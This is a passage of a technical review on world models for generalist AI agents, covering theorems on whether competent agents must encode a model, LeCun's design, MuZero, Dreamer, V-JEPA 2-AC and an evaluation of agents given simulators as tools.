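An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives in the spill question succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing about what it has learned. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The questioner then looks for the point where the more likely opening action changes. The error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, but its upper bound is higher than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the bound is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

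The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing useful. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually get into the right position, and will do so repeatedly. The only intelligent decision is the first one, when the agent has to pick the more likely alternative. A blindfolded robot could therefore meet the requirement if its choice reflected the odds of a spill, and it might achieve the goal without detecting that it had.

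The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state, such as whether the tea has actually spilled. If the goals refer only to the agent's observations, and every state looks the same to it, an optimal agent needs no information about the environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. Both limits matter for real robots, because their builders can often train and score them only on what sensors record, and their owners need tasks finished in a reasonable time.

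Cifuentes also simplified the questions. A goal such as "exactly 12 spills in 25 turns" covers about 5.2 million orders of events. His version offers the agent just two sequences, such as one turn with a spill or several in a row without one. If the spill probability is 0.3, the chance of three turns without a spill is 0.34 and the chance of four is 0.24. A robot that chooses optimally would pick three spill-free turns over one spill, but one spill over four spill-free turns. Those two choices place the spill probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

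### Agents that are competent only in places

Even so, an agent may be good at some goals and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is normal in large environments, where success often depends on a few critical steps. For example, an online shopping agent has to log in and submit the checkout form, but it can be wrong about most other pages without affecting the purchase.

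The paper proves that a suboptimal agent cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed value if goals can be arbitrarily deep. The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls short and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the start each time. If the agent succeeds 95 percent as often as the best agent on one round, and handles every round in the same way, it will complete 14 rounds in a row less than half as often as the best agent.

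This result applies only to deterministic policies whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. Such a policy cannot turn left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second, so it fails at even some goals of depth two. Richens and colleagues' agents can use their whole history, and their theorem requires competence only up to a chosen depth, so the results do not conflict. But this result is a reason for caution about their remark that any failure rate below 1 yields an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, because a real agent's failure rate is likely to rise with depth.

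Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's model one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r spills and exactly r + 1 in a given number of turns. The value of r at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the probability and a range around it. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the limit on the error is about 0.037, tighter than Richens and colleagues' 0.053. But with more trials, Lu and colleagues' limit never falls below 0.031, and beyond about 250 trials Richens and colleagues' limit is tighter.

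The certification step needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, because the algorithm certifies a transition only if the true value lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest getting the probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. Once a transition has been certified, reading the estimate from the agent's choices needs no further outside information.

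The procedure can therefore audit an agent in a known test environment, but it can't reveal how an unknown environment works. In the experiments, certified transitions had smaller errors than uncertified ones. This result is less striking because the filter had already compared the agent's answers with the truth, which accounts for part of the difference.

A second, more informative experiment used a maze with 625 states. The researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to reach the pen and paper. The agent planned with an explicit model, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment. The test therefore shows that errors in such a model affect behaviour, but not that other agents contain a model.

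### Environments that change

All these results concern an agent with many goals in one environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem for agents that have to cope with changes to the environment. They showed that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more information than pursuing new goals. For example, suppose the mug tilts and the tea spills within the same time step. To pursue goals in an unchanged home, the robot needs only the probability that the two happen together. If its owner puts a lid on the mug, tilting no longer spills the tea, and to adapt, the robot must have learned that tilting caused the spill.

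*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent must remember when it isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two homes have identical halls, but the kitchen is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If a robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory on reaching the hall must usually differ between the two homes. This requirement is stronger the more often good routes pass through the hall and the more a wrong turn reduces the robot's performance.

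An agent can remember enough to act well without storing a full model of each environment, because its memory can leave out differences that do not affect its choice of action. If sharp turns cause spills 30 percent of the time in one home and 60 percent in the other, the robot might turn gently in both and never need to tell them apart. Yamin and colleagues can recover the agent's local transition probabilities from its memory only by making the stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of extra test goals about single steps.

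### The good regulator theorem

Researchers have long cited the good regulator theorem for the idea that control requires a model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that keeps a system within bounds, such as a thermostat.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a single action. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model. But the mapping can assign the same action to every state, so a robot that always turns gently would qualify, even though nothing in it depends on whether the mug is full and no one could use it to predict a spill. Richens and colleagues'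 own theorem avoids this problem because it requires the agent's choices to determine the environment's transition probabilities, within a stated error.

### What the theorem means for architecture

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

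Richens and colleagues define an agent in a way that treats the whole system as one policy, since the questioner sets a goal and reads the first action. A single network, a set of modules and a robot with a built-in simulator would therefore all yield the same model if they made the same choices, although the paper does not compare modular systems with single networks. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also yield that model, but someone would have needed the predictions to fill it in.

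Different modules can therefore hold different parts of the model. Suppose the wheels slip on a turn with probability 0.1 and the arm independently jerks with probability 0.2. The probability of both is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The driving module could hold the first number and the arm module the second, and a simple program could multiply them when a goal involves both. This system could meet the theorem's conditions without a central world model.

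Multiplying separate predictions does not work when the functions interact, as when the robot tips over because it drives fast with its arm stretched out. To do well at goals that involve both the wheels and the arm, the robot's choices must reflect the probability of tipping, so some part of the system needs information about the two together. The theorem thus supports integration between functions whose actions affect each other. It does not require speech to use the same predictor, or the predictor to be a separate component.

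Richens and colleagues argue that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and they take this as a reason to build systems with explicit world models. The first claim follows for agents that meet their conditions, if "model-free" means lacking information about the world. But the theorem alone does not show that an explicit model is needed, because if engineers could train a single policy to be competent at enough goals, it would encode a world model anyway. The case for a separate model then depends on other advantages the paper lists, such as learning from less data, planning for new goals and being easier to inspect.

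Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting a model from a capable agent so that people can check its plans for safety. That would be hard for a large system, because every transition needs its own series of questions, and the household robot's full table had 10¹⁵ entries. They call for more scalable methods. The related procedure for causal models assumes unlimited exact answers from the policy, and *Math for AI safety* lists its performance with a limited sample as an open problem.

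The theorem also does not cover permanent damage, such as a broken mug, where foresight matters most, because the proof relies on trials the robot can repeat.

The theorem assumes that the agent has one state and one action space, which are two of the five requirements for a central model. Its main conclusion is that the agent can predict consequences, the third requirement, although the predictions may be scattered through the system. For choosing between actions, it uses the probability of achieving a given goal, which doesn't determine how to weigh a late delivery against a spilled mug. The theorem does not cover corrections that reach every function, because the questioner examines a finished policy that no longer learns.

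## Agents built around a learned world model

Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent's knowledge of its environment can be spread throughout its policy. Some researchers instead give the agent a separate network that learns to predict the environment, and build the rest of the agent around it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes two uses for such a network. An agent can plan with it each time it acts, as the game-playing program MuZero and the robot-arm system V-JEPA 2-AC do, or train a policy on its predictions before acting, as the Dreamer agents do.

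### LeCun's design

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent with a single world model at its centre. LeCun (2022) called the document a position paper expressing his vision, not a technical paper in the traditional sense. His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts which states would follow from an imagined sequence of actions.
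- The cost module reduces a state to one number, the "energy", which measures the agent's discomfort.
- Short-term memory holds the current and predicted states with their costs.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first action in it.
- The configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

The cost module combines a fixed intrinsic cost with a trainable critic that learns to predict the intrinsic cost's future values, according to teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun’s vision for creating autonomous machines* compares the intrinsic cost to hunger, pain and fear. For the household robot, a spill could carry an intrinsic cost, and the critic could learn that a full mug near the edge of a table often leads to a spill. To fetch the tea, the actor might propose a fast route and a slow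 one. The world model would predict spilled tea on the fast route and a late delivery on the slow one, and the cost module would score both outcomes on the same scale.

LeCun (2022) titled the design "Modular Architecture for Autonomous AI" in slides for a colloquium, but training would tie the modules closely together. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun explains that the cost module is differentiable. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in any earlier signal would change the cost, and use the result to improve a plan or adjust the other modules.

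According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online summary of LeCun's proposal, he would use one world model for every task so that the tasks can share hardware and knowledge. He also speculates that human common sense and reasoning by analogy come from having a single model. For example, a robot that has learned how tea sloshes could apply that knowledge to soup. The model would also work at several levels of abstraction, with slowly changing features for long plans and detailed ones for immediate decisions. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) makes the related argument that many tasks and policies share one world with one set of physical laws.

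Functions gain more from sharing a world model when they have more in common. Driving and carrying both involve momentum, but knowing the physics of a mug helps little in a conversation about the weather. A shared model could also become a bottleneck. If the configurator sets it up for one task at a time, the robot can't use it to plan a route and a difficult reply simultaneously.

### MuZero's model of rewards

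DeepMind's program AlphaZero searched through future moves in chess and Go using exact rules that its programmers supplied. In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced its successor, MuZero, which learned a substitute for the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a vector with no prescribed meaning. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third estimates a hidden state's *value*, the total reward still to come, and gives a policy indicating which moves are worth trying.

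MuZero plans by searching a tree of hidden states. It scores each branch by adding up the rewards along it and an estimate of the value of what comes after. Suppose a robot planned this way and discounted the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. A sharp turn earns 1 point for speed and leads to a state worth 5, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A gentle turn earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 8, for a total of 7.2. The search then explores promising branches more deeply, and the results can reverse an early preference such as this one for the gentle turn.

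Training adjusts all three networks until the predicted rewards match those in real games, the predicted values match the games' results, and the predicted policies match the choices made by the search. The hidden state does not need to contain enough information to redraw the board. This saves capacity but makes the state less useful to other functions. For example, if a tea-carrying robot's state left out the colour of the mug, its speech function could not answer a question about the blue mug.

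MuZero played board games and Atari video games, which have fixed rules and a limited set of moves, and it used a separately trained network for each game.

### Practice on imagined sequences

The Dreamer agents keep a fuller state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its state consists of a memory, which a network updates after every action, and a compact code for the latest observation. From this state the model predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and reconstructs the observation. It also learns to predict the next code from the memory alone, so it can keep predicting without new images.

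Training repeats a cycle:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to predict the stored sequences.
3. Starting from stored moments, the policy (called the actor) and the world model generate 15 further steps without the environment.
4. A network called the critic estimates the reward beyond those steps, and the actor shifts towards actions that led to higher totals.

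DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts in the real environment. A robot trained this way would have practised thousands of imagined turns with a full mug, so it would turn gently without searching first. Using the model therefore doesn't cause the delay before acting that was one of Brooks's complaints about robots that plan.

The 15 imagined steps cover only a small part of the discounted reward that the agent is trained to maximise. DreamerV3 multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay. If rewards arrived evenly forever, the first 15 steps would account for 1 − 0.997¹⁵, or about 4 percent, of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the other 96 percent. Short imagined sequences therefore limit the damage from errors in the world model, but they make the agent depend on the accuracy of the critic.

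Hafner and colleagues also used 14 tasks to test which training signals mattered. DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on task-specific signals from rewards and values. This favours a shared model, because the reconstruction signal is not specific to any task.

DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from simulated robots to three-dimensional mazes. Its developers trained a separate agent for each task and left a single world model across domains to future work. On the Atari games, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero overall with a fraction of the computing power. It scored about 10,600 to MuZero's 1,700 in Berzerk, but only about 11,000 to MuZero's 56,800 in Alien.

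### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and craft tools. To get a diamond, a player must work up from wood to stone to iron tools and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Researchers use this task to test planning over many steps because an early mistake can block every later step.

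In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took on a harder version of the task. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings of people playing, without interacting with the game during training. They chose this restriction because a half-trained robot practising in a real home would be slow and could be dangerous.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
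| Experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Input | 64 × 64 image, inventory and health | 640 × 360 image |
| Actions | One list, with ready-made crafting commands | Keyboard and mouse |
| Length of an episode | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison did. The 0.4 percent is DreamerV3's success rate per episode at the end of training. It isn't directly comparable with Dreamer 4's rate, because DreamerV3 had simpler controls and an easier way of breaking blocks. Dreamer 4's rate is based on only about seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 percent.

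Dreamer 4's results on earlier milestones are more informative. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of episodes and an iron one in 29 percent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, was trained to imitate the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. The offline version of VPT, a 2022 OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of web video, rarely got past making sticks.

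Dreamer 4 learned in three phases. First, a network learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues then trained it to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict whether each task would succeed. Finally, the policy practised on imagined sequences while the main network stayed fixed. They compared the agent before and after this last phase, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of practice. The practice made the agent faster and more successful, with larger gains at the harder milestones.

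Two design choices keep the predictions from becoming too optimistic. The policy can read the world model's internal state, but the task can't influence the predictions. If it could, the network might predict a diamond because the goal was a diamond, whatever the agent did. The researchers also trained the predictor on ordinary stretches of play rather than on selected successful ones.

During the test, the researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of prompts that took it from one task to the next, so it did not work out the route to a diamond by itself. The model also has a context of only 9.6 seconds, under 1 percent of the 20 minutes a person needs to get a diamond. People playing inside the model's predictions completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But objects in the inventory sometimes changed without cause,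 and the researchers describe the model as far from a full copy of the game.

### Planning towards a picture

Dreamer's models learn by reconstructing images. LeCun preferred a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts embeddings instead. A JEPA for video hides parts of a clip and predicts their embeddings from those of the visible parts. It can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field. *World Models* describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

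This kind of training has a trivial solution, in which the encoder, the network that turns video into embeddings, gives every video the same embedding. The predictions would then be perfect, but the embeddings would not distinguish one video from another. To avoid this, the embeddings to be predicted come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which is not updated directly to reduce the prediction error.

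In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun (2025), trained an encoder in this way on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder had no information about actions, so the team froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The recordings included failures and were not labelled by task or success. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.

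A person specifies the goal with a picture, such as a cup in its new place. The system scores a possible action a by its "energy":

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the embedding of the current camera picture, s is the position of the gripper, P is the predicted embedding after the action, and z_goal is the embedding of the goal picture. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. To find an action with low energy, the system draws 800 random candidates, keeps the best ones and draws new candidates around them. After ten rounds it carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and starts again.

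Planning this way takes 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor, or about 2 milliseconds per candidate. The team also planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia. Cosmos took 4 minutes per action to test a tenth as many candidates, or about 0.3 seconds each. At that speed, moving one object would take more than an hour.

The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot policy trained by imitation on over a million recordings and then on the full collection from which the 62 hours came. The success rates below are averages over ten trials in each laboratory.

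| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. With so few trials, this may be chance. It may also reflect the help the system received on the longer task, where people supplied two intermediate pictures and fixed how many steps to spend on each. The system has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, so the researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

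Planning again after every action makes up for some inaccuracy. In one test, the correct move was about 10 centimetres to one side, but the energy was lowest at about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot that moves half the distance and plans again will still reach the target.

V-JEPA 2-AC implements part of LeCun's design. Its encoder is the perception module, its predictor is the world model, its search is the actor, and the distance to the goal image is a fixed cost. It has no trained critic to evaluate outcomes beyond the planned steps, and no configurator, so people choose the intermediate goals. It also does not predict at several levels of abstraction.

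With small additional networks, the encoder also recognised actions in videos and predicted what a cook would do one second later. Together with a language model, it answered questions about videos. These functions and the arm share the encoder, but only the arm uses the predictor of actions and their results.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

A model that predicts many steps ahead has to take its own predictions as input, so early errors affect later ones. Suppose each prediction adds an error of e to the estimated position of a mug, and each step multiplies the existing error by g. After k steps the error is

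e(1 + g + g² + … + gᵏ⁻¹).

No single number of steps is safe for every task, because the total error depends heavily on g. With e = 1 centimetre and k = 15, the errors add up to 15 centimetres if g = 1, as when a robot rolls across an open floor. If g = 0.8, as when a funnel-shaped dock guides the robot into place, the error stays below 5 centimetres however long the plan is. If g = 1.2, as when a mug begins to tip, the error reaches 72 centimetres.

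These systems limit prediction errors in different ways. DreamerV3 stops predicting after 15 steps and relies on its critic beyond that point. V-JEPA 2-AC trains partly on its own predictions, two steps at a time, and takes a new picture after every action. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames given to its model, so that small flaws in the model's own output matter less.

Dreamer 4 also changes what the network predicts. Models of its type turn random noise into a picture in several passes. Many learn the direction from the noise to the clean picture, but Hafner and colleagues found that this led to subtle errors that built up over long videos, so they trained theirs to predict the clean picture directly. They measured the statistical distance between 20-second generated videos and real ones, where lower is better. The finished model scored 57, and the same design with the older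 method scored 124.

Taking a new picture corrects the model's estimate of the state but doesn't extend the plan. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues explain that longer plans are harder because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. If 800 samples cover the choices for one action, covering two actions equally densely takes 640,000, although repeatedly narrowing the search reduces the number needed in practice. Picking up a cup without intermediate goal pictures requires longer plans, because the arm may first have to move away from its position in the final goal picture.

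### Benefits and limits of an explicit model

The best evidence for explicit world models is that they can learn from video with few recorded actions. Video is plentiful, but records of actions and their results are scarce. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of gameplay video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of picture accuracy, it achieved 85 and 100 percent of the improvement that the full set of actions brought. In another test, it received actions only from the game's ordinary landscape. It still gained about three quarters of the benefit of full action data in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without actions. An agent that learns by imitation can't use such video directly because it has no actions to copy, so VPT needed another network to infer them.

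V-JEPA 2-AC shows the same pattern, but its comparison with Octo is less clear. It used far fewer robot recordings but also trained on a million hours of video, so the two systems differ in more than whether they plan. The Dreamer comparisons also need care. In a set of maze tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than two other algorithms did after a billion, but Hafner and colleagues note that those algorithms were not designed to use data efficiently.

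Explicit world models also let agents practise more cheaply and safely. Yang proposes that agents train mostly inside a world model and act in the real world only occasionally, to check results and collect data that would improve both the agent and the model. Even software agents can do harm while training, since a half-trained agent with access to a live account could move someone's money. Yang also wants the model to predict how much time and money an action will take, so that an agent can try quicker and cheaper actions first.

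The main objection is that an agent can do no better than its model allows, and may do worse. Planning favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 800 equally good plans, and its estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, it will overestimate the plan it ranks highest by about 3 points. Comparing more plans makes this worse, because it gives the planner more errors to choose from. If the model has never seen a mug tip over at high speed, the fastest turn may look best because the model is wrong about it.

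An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can correct such errors. When DreamerV3 tries a plan that its world model wrongly predicts will work, the failure is added to its stored experience and the model learns from it. Dreamer 4 had no such feedback, so its training penalised behaviour that strayed far from that of the recorded players. This reduces the agent's exposure to the model's errors, but it also discourages strategies that people rarely used. Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it had an iron pickaxe. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of model error from other causes, such as the time limit.

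A learned world model can also be inspected, though some designs make this easier than others. Dreamer's predictions can be turned into video, and people can play inside them, which is how the researchers found the changing inventory. A person would need another trained network to turn MuZero's hidden states or V-JEPA 2-AC's embeddings into images. Even Dreamer's video doesn't show why the policy picks an action, because the policy doesn't plan when it acts.

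Designers don't have to choose strictly between a model and a policy. Zhu points out that both are parts of one probability distribution over actions and observations. If h is the history so far, a is the next action and o′ is the observation after it, then

p(a, o′|h) = p(a|h) × p(o′|h, a).

The factor p(a|h) is a policy if the history h includes the task, and p(o′|h, a) is a world model. One network can learn both, as some recent robot models do by predicting video and movements together.

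### How close these agents come to a central model

On paper, LeCun's design has a component for each of the five requirements. The working systems meet some of them, within much narrower worlds.

Agents built around a learned world model come close to having a shared state. DreamerV3's actor, critic and reward predictor all use the same state, and Dreamer 4 uses a single network for its 20 tasks. But Dreamer 4's state covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so a robot relying on it would lose track of a mug soon after leaving the kitchen.

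Each system has a single action space. Dreamer 4's is the widest, with 23 keys that can be up or down and 121 mouse movements, which makes about a billion combinations. To handle this many, the network predicts each key and the mouse movement separately. V-JEPA 2-AC controls one arm and its gripper. None of these action spaces combines speech with movement.

All of these agents predict the consequences of actions, which is the requirement they meet most clearly. Their predictions are reliable over seconds, but the tasks can last many minutes.

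Each system can compare actions within a task, either by expected reward or by distance from a goal image, but has no scale for comparing one task with another. Dreamer 4's final training phase uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others. This helps it learn 20 tasks at once but doesn't help it decide whether to delay one task for another. V-JEPA 2-AC has a similar limitation, since it treats a broken cup as bad only to the extent that the cup's embedding differs from the goal's.

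Each new observation updates the current state used by every part of these agents. The agents correct the world model itself less often. DreamerV3 updates its world model from new experience throughout training, and its actor then practises on the improved predictions, but each agent learns only one task, so the improvement helps only that task. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC did not learn from their tests. If the robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC drops a cup, the next image shows where the cup fell, but the predictor would make the same mistake again.

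## Giving an agent a simulator as a tool

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC depend on their world models by design, since Dreamer 4 trained its policy on predictions and V-JEPA 2-AC uses them to plan every move. Engineers could instead give a finished agent a simulator to consult when it chooses. They could then improve the simulator without retraining the agent. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested whether nine existing models benefit from such a tool. Most did slightly worse with it on interactive tasks, even though the simulator for those tasks was an exact copy of the environment.

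### The choice between acting and simulating

The agents are *vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and reply in text. At each turn the agent picks an action, or a short sequence of actions, and decides whether to carry it out or simulate it. The simulator starts from the current state and returns up to three pictures of the result, but only carrying out the actions changes the real environment. Both kinds of result go into one record, which the agent reads before its next turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or has used 15 turns, including those spent on simulations.

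A household robot built this way could simulate a sharp turn with a full mug of tea, find that the tea spills, and turn gently instead. But it would first have to decide that the turn was worth simulating.

Qian and colleagues ran every model in three modes. The instructions either left out the simulator, offered it as an option, or required a simulation before every real action. There were four interactive tasks:

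- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole.
- Navigation, in which it looks for a target in a three-dimensional indoor scene.
- PrimitiveSkill, in which it picks up, places and pushes objects with a simulated robot arm.
- Sokoban, in which it pushes boxes onto marked squares. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good.

For these tasks the researchers copied the environment in its current state and ran the agent's proposed actions in the copy, so the simulator's accuracy was not a limiting factor. The copy could also show things the agent had not yet seen, such as the true view around a corner. *ParallelWorld* (2026), which describes a method for planning with several simulated futures, points out that a learned world model would have to guess this information.

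The researchers also used four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures: 3DSRBench, MMSI Bench, SAT and Spatial-MM Object. Many of the questions concern positions and viewpoints. For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that took one of the pictures and a written request, such as to move a chair to the left. Its output sometimes had flaws that confused the agents, so the interactive tasks are the cleaner test.

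### Success with and without access

The table gives averages over all the interactive tasks. The second column shows how many episodes included at least one simulation when simulating was optional.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation | Success, no access | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
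| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With optional access to the simulator, six models did worse and one stayed the same. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one and two points, and the researchers ran each case once, so gains that small could be due to chance. GPT-5 rose from 77 to 89 percent on FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 percent on Sokoban, but lost three points in Navigation. According to the abstract, the rate of misuse of the predictions was about 15 percent and losses were up to 5 percent. In the results, however, Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated in nearly every episode, lost eight points.

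On the visual questions, no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a point. Five of the nine models called the simulator on fewer than 1 percent of questions, and GPT-5 never called it. The two Llama models called it on more than a third of questions, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

Qian and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model succeeded only with access to the simulator or only without it. These counts are very noisy. On 4 to 9 percent of the questions in each set, GPT-5 was right without access and wrong with it, although it never used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in 0.3 percent of Navigation episodes, yet its result changed in 31 percent of all Navigation episodes.

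In the interactive tasks, all nine models did worst when they had to simulate. This is partly because of the turn limit. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns for acting. The researchers report no meaningful difference in the number of steps between modes, but in their data GPT-5-mini's average episode grew from 7.2 turns without access to the simulator to 13.3 when simulation was compulsory. The optional mode is a fairer test, because an agent that is running out of turns can stop simulating and act.

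### When to simulate, how to read the result and what to do next

To find out why simulations helped or hurt, the researchers read 60 cases and drew up eight explanations for each outcome. They then had GPT-4o compare the runs and label the remaining cases. Its main explanation matched theirs in 49 of the 60 cases. Some of the differences it labeled were noise, so the labels are only a rough guide.

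Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three faults. One is that the agents are bad at deciding when and what to simulate. Some never use the simulator, while others use it repeatedly. Agents tended to succeed less when they ran more simulations, though this may be partly because they simulate more on harder tasks. They also have to choose what to simulate because they can't try everything. With four possible moves, there are 64 sequences of three moves, far more than an agent can test in 15 turns.

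Agents also misread the results, especially on the visual questions, where a vague request produces an ambiguous picture that then misleads the agent. The third fault is in acting on what they have learned. In the interactive tasks, agents often looped or kept revising their plans without making progress.

One failure in the error analysis combines these faults. A model forms a guess and uses the simulator to confirm it. Suppose it compares two pictures of a room and guesses that the chair moved left. It simulates the chair moving left, gets a plausible picture and becomes more confident in its guess, even if the camera moved and the chair stayed where it was. The researchers suggest simulating several rival explanations and picking the one that best matches the evidence.

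The instructions given to the agents may have encouraged some of this behaviour. In the worked example for visual questions, the agent tests a single guess about a chair in this way. The instructions also described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was exact in the interactive tasks, so an agent that gave its results little weight was partly following instructions.

### An exact model that stays outside the agent

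In the interactive tasks, the predictions were correct and the agents could get them at any time, but they rarely led to better actions. Attaching a good world model to a system is therefore not enough to integrate the two.

This set-up meets one of the five requirements for a central model, prediction, as well as any system could. Within each task, the simulator also accepts the same actions as the environment. The shared state is weaker, because the simulator holds the exact state while the agent has only pictures, text and a record that mixes real events with simulated ones. The system has no common scale for comparing outcomes, so the language model has to judge them from the pictures. Corrections don't last either, because a simulated fall into a hole changes only the text the agent reads next, and the agent may make the same move in another episode.

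The results apply to models available by 2025 that had not been trained to use the simulator. The study left out Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude because of their cost. Sokoban is also a poor test of whether the simulator hurts performance, since no model solved more than 6 percent of the puzzles without it and scores had little room to fall.

### Simulators that predict in text

Many language-model agents work with web pages, program code and databases, where a simulator can describe the next state in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these simulators, called *text world models*. Given a state and a possible action, they describe what would follow, such as the page after a click or the error message after a command. Researchers build them by training a language model on recorded actions and results, by prompting an existing language model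 to predict the result, or by having one write a simulation program.

A simulator can predict the whole next state or only what changes. A web page may contain thousands of words or symbols while a click alters only a few items, so predicting the change takes less computation. But in one comparison that Li and colleagues describe, plain-language descriptions of changes lost accuracy fastest as plans grew longer.

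In structured text games, trained models predict the next full state correctly about 99 percent of the time. If errors were independent, a 20-step prediction would be correct at every step about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). That is accurate enough for many short plans, but an agent still has to use the prediction well.

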